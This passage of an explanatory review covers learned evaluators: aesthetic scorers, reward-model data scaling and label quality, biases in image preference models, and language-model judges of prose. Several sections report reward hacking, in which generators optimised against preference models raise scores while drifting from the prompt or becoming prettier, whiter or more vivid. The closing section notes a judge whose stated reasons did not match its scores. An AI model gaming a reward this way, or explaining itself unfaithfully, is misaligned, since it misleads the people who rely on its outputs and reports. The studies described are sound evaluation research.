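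Jadhav and colleagues also prompted six general models that handle both images and text to score the 3,000 photographs. The models were given none of the ratings, and their combined score reached a correlation of 0.835. Some of the models' training data may have included the photographs. Still, a model trained broadly on images seems to need fewer ratings, or none, to predict average taste.

Offerman found weaker agreement on the building images, where the predictor explained 24% of the variation in people's average ratings. Its scores all lay between 4.4 and 6.1, while people used more of the scale. Training to minimise squared error tends to narrow the range of scores when the embedding explains only part of the variation, because predicting close to the average keeps the expected error low when a picture's rating is uncertain.

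### How small rating sets mislead

Small rating sets cause at least four problems, and collecting more ratings of the same kind reliably reduces only one of them, random error. Suppose individual ratings of a picture have a standard deviation of 2 points around the public's average. With n ratings, the standard error of the picture's mean score is 2/√n, which is 0.14 points for 210 ratings and about 1.8 points for 1.2 ratings. If the public would give one picture 6 and another 5, a single rating of each would put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. With 210 ratings of each, this would almost never happen.

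Training averages out much of this error, because features such as strong contrast recur in thousands of pictures. For a linear model with d weights, fitted to N separate ratings, noise in the ratings adds roughly this much to the average squared error of its predictions:

σ² · d / N

Here σ is the spread of individual ratings. With σ = 2 and d = 769, the typical error is about 0.8 points for the 5,000 ratings behind version 1, and would be about 0.13 for the 176,000 SAC ratings that LAION had for version 2. Having one rating per picture was therefore a serious weakness in version 1 but probably a minor one in version 2.

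The remaining error affects some pictures more than others. If a weight is too high, it inflates the score of every picture with the corresponding feature. Choosing the top 5% of two billion images, as LAION did with version 1, favors pictures with inflated scores.

A narrow group of raters causes an error that more ratings from the same group don't remove. Suppose people's liking for neon lettering has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average taste of 18 people will typically differ from that of their population by about 0.35 points, however many logos each of them rates. If that population consists of AI enthusiasts, recruiting a thousand more will measure their taste more precisely but won't correct for how it differs from other people's.

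LAION's attempt to get more ratings had the same limitation, because the new raters would again have been people who generate AI images. In *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky (2023) called the three rating sets "limited", at about 400,000 image-rating pairs in total. They announced that users of Stable Horde, a free image-generation service run by volunteers, would supply more ratings in exchange for priority in the queue. That reward would also have given users a reason to rate quickly. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a new aesthetic scorer as of January 2026.

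Narrow training material is a separate problem, because even representative raters can only judge the pictures they are shown. Version 2 learned from contest photographs taken before 2013, the output of early image generators, and logos, so its scores for carved masks or cubist paintings are extrapolations. Jadhav and colleagues cite a case of poor transfer involving a network trained to predict individuals' taste in photographs. It reached a correlation of 0.62 on new photographs after seeing 100 of each person's ratings, but only 0.21 on artworks with different raters.

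Finally, several models can fit the same ratings equally well and disagree about new pictures. Imagine a rating set in which every colourful picture is also sharp and every dull one is blurred. Let the score be

score = 5 + a · colour + b · sharpness

where each feature is 0 or 1. Any a and b that add up to 2 fit the ratings equally well. For a sharp grey picture, however, a model with a = 2 and b = 0 predicts 5, while one with a = 0 and b = 2 predicts 7. More pictures of the same two kinds would never settle the matter, but a single rating of a sharp grey picture could.

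Schuhmann's choice of the linear model may be an example. He couldn't determine from the ratings which model to use on web images, so he relied on his own taste.

### More labels or better labels?

Reward models for text learn from comparisons, and researchers have measured more carefully how their accuracy grows with the number of labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives a rough formula for comparisons of helpfulness:

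accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. A model with 100 billion parameters would score about 68% with 5,000 comparisons and 72% with 80,000, and would need more than 16 million to reach 80%. The formula was fitted to one dataset, and the learning curves looked quite different on comparisons of summaries. It must also fail for very small sets, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

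*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. As the data grew, the models kept improving on tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers, and the largest model improved consistently on questions with definite answers. On tests of subjective preference, more data soon stopped helping, and the loss sometimes rose.

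Length is part of the explanation. Early in training, the models identified the winner 82% of the time when it was the longer answer, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. They relied less on length as training went on, although doing so still helped on some of the tests. Correcting for length and formatting revealed an advantage for the 72-billion-parameter model over the 7-billion-parameter one, but no benefit from more data. Wang and colleagues suspect that voters and test raters have different preferences.

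They also fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter base model on three existing datasets, without the forum votes. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which it then chose the better answer, after the same correction:

| Training set | Pairs | Human preference | Mathematics | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8 | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 69.6 |
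| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1 | 79.4 | 60.5 |

With over a hundred times as many pairs, agreement with human preferences rose by only 3.4 points, and accuracy on harmlessness fell by 9 points. But the sets differ in more than size. For example, trained people labelled HelpSteer2 and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so HelpSteer2 may have nearly matched UltraFeedback with fewer pairs because its labels were better. Training on the forum votes before HelpSteer2 raised HelpSteer2's human-preference score to 66.7%, which is higher than the score from training on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs alone.

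If a fraction q of the labels are wrong at random, the useful signal in each label is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels as if all were correct. That is four times as many when a quarter of the labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong. Collecting more labels does not correct a consistent bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer.

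*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested quality against quantity more directly. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs from public sources did not improve the starting model. For the curated data, people checked a small portion under strict rules, and language models checked the rest using those verdicts as examples. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Training on the rejected pairs with their labels swapped also helped, which suggests that many of them had the winner and loser reversed.

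The way people checked the labels made a large difference. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks:

- When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose to 71.4.
- When they also saw notes on the task and on what a good answer would need, it rose to 72.1.
- When they followed the full procedure, which included using search engines and running code, it rose to 74.2.

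Each group of annotations covered different pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be noise. The last gain is too large to be explained by the choice of pairs. In a separate comparison, letting language models filter the data without human examples added only 0.1 points. But several of the benchmarks test factual or technical correctness, where looking things up helps. An annotator can't look up which of two poems is better, so the gain may not carry over to matters of taste.

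In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements on each of a smaller number of pairs, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. Reward models trained on the resulting 40,476 samples scored 82.4% on one benchmark and 73.7% on another, about ten points above earlier reward models. Agreement between annotators was very high, at 0.89 where 1 is perfect, but it was measured after outlying judgements and disputed pairs had been removed.

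Dropping disputed pairs removes careless labels, but it also removes cases where people really disagree. Taylor and colleagues report that the most disputed images among the AVA photographs tended to be the unconventional ones. A scorer trained only on images with broad agreement would have little basis for judging unconventional work.

Small human-labelled sets remain important in recent systems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. It added synthetic pairs in which a strong model wrote the bad answer and a weaker model wrote the good one. In some of these, the strong model answered a slightly altered question, so its answer was fluent but off topic. Such pairs make it harder for a reward model to succeed by favouring the stronger model's style.

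A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide whether to collect several ratings of each item or to rate more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined this with three sets of conversations that people had labelled for emotion. In one set, an additional label on an item reduced the error in predicting other people's labels by 0.58 units, and the next one reduced it by 0.22. In all 15 comparisons, spreading the budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. By that standard, SAC's 1.2 ratings per picture were a reasonable use of volunteers' time.

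Testing an evaluator requires more ratings per item than training one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which studied ratings of unsafe and toxic text, found that collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to reach statistically significant results. In training, a noisy label is averaged with thousands of others, but when a test item has only one rating, a disagreement could come from either an evaluator's mistake or an unusual rater. SAC's ratings would therefore make a poor test set even if they were adequate for training.

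### Learning one person's taste

If people disagree about pictures, a developer could train a separate scorer for each person, as Baluja and colleagues tried to do, but each scorer would then have very few ratings to learn from. Jadhav and colleagues tested this on 200 people who had each rated photographs from 1 to 5. A scorer fitted to ten of a person's ratings predicted that person's ranking of other photographs with an average correlation of 0.33. A scorer given no information about the person, which predicted from other people's tastes, reached 0.64.

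Their method starts from the crowd and moves towards the individual as ratings arrive. In the simplest case, the scorer has one thing to learn, such as how many extra points a person gives to black-and-white photographs. The best estimate is a weighted average of what the person's own ratings suggest and what is typical of the crowd. The weight on the person's own ratings is

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

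where n is the number of relevant ratings, σ is the noise in each one, and τ is how much people differ in this respect. If σ is 1 and τ is 0.2, ten ratings get a weight of 29% and a hundred get 80%. Jadhav and colleagues do the same for 391 weights at once. They learn from other raters which combinations of weights vary between people, and a new user's ratings move the estimate mainly along those lines.

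This raised the correlation on photographs from 0.640 with no personal ratings to 0.648 with ten and 0.676 with a hundred. The improvement was small because most people's taste in these photographs was close to the average. On artworks, where tastes differ more, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.53 with ten ratings and 0.63 with a hundred. Personal ratings therefore help most where a scorer that predicts average taste is least accurate. The method still depends on having many other raters of similar images, and it works least well for people whose tastes are unlike any of theirs.

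Choosing the right pictures can make each rating more informative. The method in *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) has a user rate pictures that are likely to divide the public, or pictures about which the user is likely to have an unusual opinion, given their personality and photographic experience. The HelpSteer3 procedure tends to discard such examples. Although a disputed picture provides little information about average taste, a person's rating of it provides a lot of information about which side they are on.

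People don't give the same picture the same rating every time, so even a perfect personal scorer would make errors. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs each. A language model interviewed the participants about their tastes and then proposed features of the photographs that might matter to them. The resulting scorers' predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the interviews and the features based on them, the average error was 0.561, so most of the accuracy came from the ratings. Other participants studied 255 of a person's ratings and the interview results, then predicted that person's remaining ratings less accurately than the scorers did.

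The scorers also came closer to people's original ratings than the same people did when they rated the photographs again. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self can, but random variation in the ratings could produce the same result. If each rating is a stable opinion plus independent noise of size s, two ratings by the same person typically differ by √2 · s, because both contain noise. A scorer that predicted the stable opinion exactly would typically differ from the original rating by only s. A scorer could therefore be wrong about the stable opinion by almost s and still come closer to the original rating than the person's second rating does.

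## What image preference models reward besides quality

Unlike LAION's aesthetic scorer, an image preference model takes the prompt into account and learns from people's choices among several images made for the same prompt. Developers use the five best-known models, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, HPSv3 and MPS, to filter training data and to rank and train image generators. These models were trained on far more human judgements than the 5,000 used for LAION's first scorer, so random error is less of a concern than the possibility that they learn whatever raters consistently liked, including features unrelated to image quality.

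### Who compared what

To train PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app, described in *Pick-a-Pic*, where people typed their own prompts and chose between two images or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user chose again. The team fine-tuned CLIP on these choices. CLIP turns the prompt and the image into lists of numbers called embeddings, and PickScore is their inner product times a constant, so it is high when the embeddings point the same way.

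The other models rely mainly on annotators judging images for prompts that someone else wrote. The details come from *ImageReward* (2023), *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), which introduced MPS, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Human choices | Who chose | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
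| PickScore | 583,747 | Users, on their own prompts | Which image they personally preferred |
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Annotators | Match to the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | Annotators | Personal appeal, match to the prompt, image quality |
| MPS | 918,315 | Annotators | Aesthetics, match to the prompt, detail and overall preference, each separately |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | Screened annotators, plus some Midjourney users | Aesthetics, match to the prompt, coherence |

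HPSv3 is the only one of the five whose training data included high-quality photographs as an upper limit on quality. Ma and colleagues chose these 57,759 photographs by running an aesthetic scorer over images from the internet and keeping the top 10% in each category, so one learned evaluator's scores helped define quality for another.

PickScore agreed with users on 70.5% of 500 held-out comparisons. On the same test, the original HPS reached 66.7%, ImageReward 61.1% and LAION's predictor 56.8%, which is no better than guessing, since ties earn partial credit and raise the guessing score above 50%. Human judges reached 68.0%, and Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman. But the judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the users had in mind when they wrote the prompts. The 2.5-point lead is also weak evidence because the sampling error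 with 500 comparisons is about two points.

Other tests give higher figures. HPSv3 matched 72.8%, 85.4% and 76.9% of human choices on three test sets. On 500 pairs of retouched images, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found agreement of 82% for HPSv2, 80% for PickScore and 77% for ImageReward. The MPS paper reports that MPS predicts preferences better than earlier models on three datasets.

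Figures from different tests aren't comparable, because they depend on how often people agree with one another. If 60% of people prefer one image, a model that always identifies the majority's favourite will match a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time.

### Attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested whether the wording of the instruction changes what people reward. Each of the 47 participants ranked 20 sets of four faces. Some participants ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The researchers told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. Afterwards, participants rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

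The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set. Neither contains any generation errors, so someone judging fidelity has little reason to favour the better-looking person. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The tendency was weaker under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity reduces the bias but does not remove it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have rated a face highly partly because they had just ranked it highly.

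Public leaderboards turn choices like these into Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player's rating rises with each win. Mannering and colleagues simulated 10,000 such contests from their participants' rankings. When the generated faces were more attractive, with a mean attractiveness of 67.9 against 34.1 for the real faces, they finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The real faces led by only about 12 points when they were the more attractive ones, by 63.5 to 53.7.

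The attractiveness gap was more than three times as large in the first contest as in the second, so the two aren't symmetrical. The researchers also picked the faces to create the gap. The simulation shows that a leaderboard could reward a generator for making prettier people, but not how much any real leaderboard does.

To find out whether preference models inherit the bias, the team took 100 photographs of celebrities and used an image-editing network to change one facial attribute at a time. With 40 attributes and four strengths of edit, this produced 16,000 images. They then measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of each edit. For four of the five preference models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes:

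| Model | Correlation of attractiveness with score |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (a later release of HPSv2) | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates of scores from LAION's predictor or plain CLIP. Since several of the preference models started out as CLIP, their bias toward attractive faces probably came from the human comparisons. An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change other things, such as the image's smoothness. But HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs, at 0.35 in each of two datasets.

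ImageReward was the least affected preference model, and its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. Its correlation with attractiveness disappeared when each image came with its own detailed caption. This fits the result of the user study, but ImageReward differs from the other models in more than the wording of its instructions. Its annotators rated each image on several scales before ranking, which may have slowed them down, and it builds on BLIP rather than CLIP.

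The bias can override an explicit request. An image generator turns random noise into a picture, and a method called ReNO adjusts that noise to raise a score without changing the generator. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and applied 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The optimisation was supposed to bring the pictures closer to the prompt, but the faces' attractiveness, as estimated by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

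### When the prompt asks for an ugly picture

Artists often want images that are blurred, gloomy or garish. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference models reward images that meet such requests. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. If the generator followed the rewritten caption, a preference model given that caption should score the second picture higher. A large vision-language model judged which picture fitted the caption better, and its judgments agreed closely with people's.

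The preference models varied widely:

| Model | Chose the picture that fitted the request |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| Original HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Every preference model did worse than CLIP and BLIP, the simpler networks most of them are built on, though only HPSv3 did worse than a coin toss. Overly complicated captions are therefore unlikely to explain the preference models' poor results.

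The results were similar for emotions. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then tested whether each model could match the correct face to a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose correctly 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's "The Scream" a score of 5.23, while polished AI images often score 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged only 5.86, which would have placed human art tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. This may be partly because HPSv3 was trained mostly on generated images and photographs, not paintings.

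Guo and colleagues also blame the way Ma and colleagues selected the training data. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and the team kept only pairs with more than 95% agreement. If agreement means the share of annotators who voted the same way, a single dissenter would exclude a pair, because 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. A pair on which the public splits 80 to 20 would then be kept about 13% of the time with nine annotators and 1.4% of the time with 19. Like the HelpSteer3 procedure, the filter discards pairs on which people really disagree, including nearly every picture that some people love and others dislike. To qualify, annotators also had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs.

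Guo and colleagues accept that image preference models do what their developers intended when they mark down a gloomy picture, but object to the aim of predicting average taste. Average taste is a sensible default, since most users want attractive images. They argue that a default shouldn't override an explicit request, and that respecting such requests need not make ordinary images worse. Google's Nano Banana, for example, handles both kinds of prompt well.

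This reply understates the defence, because the people who checked the vision-language model's verdicts judged which picture fitted the request, not which one they preferred. A typical annotator might well choose the pretty picture even after reading a prompt that asks for an ugly one. If so, HPSv3 predicts annotators correctly, and the question is whether an annotator's choice is the right measure of quality when the person who wrote the prompt wanted something else.

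The results hint that it matters who chose the images a preference model learned from. PickScore and the original HPS, which did best of the six models, learned from users choosing among images for their own prompts. The other four learned mainly from annotators. Six models are too few to settle this, since chance alone would put those two on top one time in 15. Age may also play a part, as the newest model did worst. But someone who asked for a blurred photograph is presumably less likely than an annotator to reject it for being blurred. A developer could go further and fit a reward to each user, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for 631 of the most active Pick-a-Pic users.

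### Race, gender and fidelity

Preference models may also favour some groups of people over others. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran ReNO on pictures of people. When ReNO optimised for PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

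For race, the team used prompts that didn't mention it, such as a request for a photo of a doctor. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian or a Black doctor, and then optimised the score. Among subjects who were not White at the start, a classifier labelled an average of 89.2% as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised the score instead of maximising it, subjects kept their apparent race much more often. The changes in apparent race therefore evidently depend on the direction of optimisation, and not just on a tendency for any disturbance to push such pictures back towards the generator's usual output, which could be mostly White doctors.

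The team also compared scores on sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest, even with unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts naming an occupation, the models tended to favour the gender that holds more of those jobs in the United States.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) seems from its title to contradict the findings above. Xu took 210 photographs of real faces and made the skin lighter or darker in small steps, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. LAION's predictor and PickScore gave near their highest scores to the unaltered photographs and penalised changes in both directions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by about as much. These two scorers seem to penalise signs of tampering more than they favour any particular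 skin tone.

The two audits don't conflict. Making someone's skin slightly lighter does not change their apparent race, which also depends on features such as hair and facial structure, and Xu says the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the earlier findings. The results also concern different models. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the strongest drift towards White subjects with HPS and ImageReward, the two families for which Xu found no clear preference for fidelity, so such a preference can't explain the drift.

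Xu's work weakens one part of the earlier audit. On 54 generated faces, LAION's predictor strongly favoured darker skin, and picking the highest-scoring of four versions shifted the selected skin tone by 26 degrees on a standard scale. On the real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees and not significant. Synthetic faces can carry rendering differences that look like a bias in the scorer, and the image sets that Abdel Magid and colleagues used to compare scores are largely synthetic. This problem matters less for their optimisation results, where the generated pictures are what a user would receive.

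### How optimised pictures drift

Yuan and colleagues studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of an image. For each task, a generator produced 16 candidates, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They then trained the generator to favour the best candidate over the worst. They repeated this with nine reward models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

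Training on HPSv2's choices made BrushNet's pictures bright, crowded with detail and unnaturally vivid. PickScore's choices led to dimmer, simpler and more muted pictures. GPT-4 rated the results out of 100 and scored the HPSv2 version 5.7 points higher for brightness, 8.0 for complexity of composition and 10.6 for vividness of colour. With FLUX.1 Fill, the differences were about a point or less.

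Yuan and colleagues traced the drift to the training data. In 1,000 pairs from the HPSv2 dataset, GPT-4 scored the winning images higher than the losing ones on all three properties, with a gap of 4.1 points for colour. In 1,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, the gaps were close to zero. The training data therefore explains well why HPSv2 favours vivid colour, but it doesn't fully explain why PickScore favours muted pictures.

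Whether a bias does harm depends on the generator. BrushNet's pictures are already vibrant, so training with HPSv2 made them too vibrant, and GPT-4 rated the version trained with PickScore higher. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and training it with HPSv2 gave the better result. But as Yuan and colleagues trained on more HPSv2 data, GPT-4's scores eventually fell while the other preference models' scores kept rising. Checking one preference model against another would have missed the problem, presumably because they share some of the same biases.

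### Averaging scores and subtracting them

One remedy is to combine several reward models. Yuan and colleagues ranked the candidates under each of the nine models and averaged the ranks, so a picture had to rank well under most of them to be chosen. In GPT-4's evaluation on their main benchmark, this ensemble came second for both generators, just behind PickScore on BrushNet and HPSv2 on FLUX.1 Fill. A developer who doesn't know which reward model suits a generator can therefore average the ranks and do nearly as well as with the best single model.

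Averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each of L models has an error of its own with variance s², and all of them share another error with variance c². The variance of the average score's error is then

c² + s²/L

Averaging nine models cuts the variance of their individual errors to a ninth but leaves their shared error unchanged. At least four of the models favor attractive faces, so averaging those four would not remove that bias. Yuan and colleagues found that their ensemble also remained vulnerable to reward hacking. A different training objective, which accounts for how strongly the models prefer one image to another, improved GPT-4's ratings further. It also amplified the models' shared biases, so the team gave more weight to two models without preference training.

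If developers know about a bias, they can subtract it from the score. Mannering and colleagues estimated each face's attractiveness with a separate network, then adjusted the preference score as little as possible to make the two nearly unrelated. For HPSv3 on one generator's images, this cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. But the correction relies on another learned evaluator, which classified faces as attractive or not with 81% accuracy. The correction also does nothing about biases nobody has noticed.

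Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, cancel biases without having to identify them. They argue that mixing reward models only trades one bias off against another. Their method scores the same image twice with the same model, once with a desired quality added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and uses the difference as the reward:

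reward = score(image, "realistic" + prompt) − score(image, "computer-rendered" + prompt)

Suppose an image scores 1.2 with the first prompt and 0.9 with the second, and the reward is the difference, 0.3. If the model gives redder images higher scores and the generator adds a red tint, both scores might rise by 0.2, but the difference would still be 0.3, so the tint would not increase the reward.

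Shen and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators judged images for 500 prompts:

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent for realism | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
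| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Relative reward | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The four methods that maximised the ordinary HPSv2.1 score all raised it, but each lowered the share of images that people rated excellent overall. The relative reward left the score unchanged and raised that share more than fivefold. A developer who chose among these models by HPSv2.1 score would have ranked the best one last, tied with the untrained generator.

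Most of this gain comes from the subtraction, because Direct-Align uses the same training technique with the ordinary score. The method still depends on the reward model recognising the quality the developer names. It worked well for "painting", the most frequent style word in the HPSv2 training data, but for "cyberpunk", which is much rarer there, it brought little improvement and left grid-like artefacts in the pictures. A bias cancels only if it affects both scores equally. If HPSv2.1 gives attractive faces a larger bonus when the prompt says "realistic", the generator can still get a higher reward by making people prettier.

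## Language models as judges of prose

Developers often have one language model grade the stories, essays and research papers that another has written. Prose has no answer key, so the standard is the judgement of some group of readers, as it was for pictures. But a judge needs no taste to assess many features of a text, such as its grammar, facts and length. A judge that relies on these can agree with people on most ordinary comparisons even if it can't tell a good story from a dull one.

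### Stories without the easy clues

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove those clues. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, in genres ranging from poetry to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter discarded about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. They kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths did not differ too much.

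The team tested ordinary reward models and generative ones, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They also prompted 14 general language models to act as judges. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each evaluator agreed with the annotators. It includes only three of the 14 prompted judges. Guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
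| AceMath-7B | Ordinary reward model | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary reward model | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Ordinary reward model | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8 | 73.3 |
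| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% and the prompted judges 53.9%. By comparison, reward models reach about 95% on the safety, factual and instruction-following tasks of RewardBench, a standard test.

Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with 81.8% for generative reward models, but the higher figure is one model's score in one language. The three generative models averaged about 65% over both languages, and the weakest was at chance in Chinese. They conclude that judging prose may require explicit reasoning, but all three models reason before scoring, so reasoning can't explain why one did so much better than the others. Among the prompted judges, those built for reasoning did no better than the rest. The best generative model's training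 probably matters more than reasoning, though the experiment doesn't isolate which part of that training helped.

The ordinary reward models may also be slightly better than their average suggests. With 1,200 pairs, guessing would nearly always score within three points of 50%, so RM-Mistral's 62.6% in English is well above chance. The average also includes AceMath, which was built to grade mathematics. AceMath's English results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but dropping one of the two rows raises the average only to 53.5%. The pairs are also only loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred texts vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, so length could still have helped an evaluator.

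Accuracy varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of English poems but only 34.8% of English scripts, and AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Some of this variation is noise, because the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 25 pairs of English poems, 23 of English scripts and 11 of Chinese poems, and a judge guessing at random on 23 pairs would typically score about ten points above or below 50%. This evidence is too weak to guide the choice of a judge for poetry. All of these evaluators date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

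### Literary-sounding nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked GPT models to rate the literary quality of short passages out of 10, as The Star reported in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. The first passage was three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. Heilig then produced increasingly far-fetched versions by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The most extreme were almost meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

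The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower their assessment of the argument. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the chatbot to recognise them. If so, the change did not fix the general weakness, since later models still rated new nonsense highly.

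The result seems to conflict with an experiment in *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026), in which a language model scored 30 real texts, from the work of Nobel Prize winners to anonymous forum posts. When Moëll then damaged texts, simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average, while removing the structure lowered it by 2.8 and removing the author's voice by 2.3. This suggests that fancy words have little effect on the judge's scores.

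Both results can hold, because Moëll removed impressive words from texts that had other merits, while Heilig added them to a passage that had little else to judge. A judge could have learned that good prose usually has structure and voice, and also that certain words usually appear in serious literature. These signs tend to occur together in ordinary texts, but a generator in training can add the words without the structure, which is much harder to build. Moëll also found that the model's stated reasons did not always match how it scored, so a judge's explanations may not reveal which signs it relies on.

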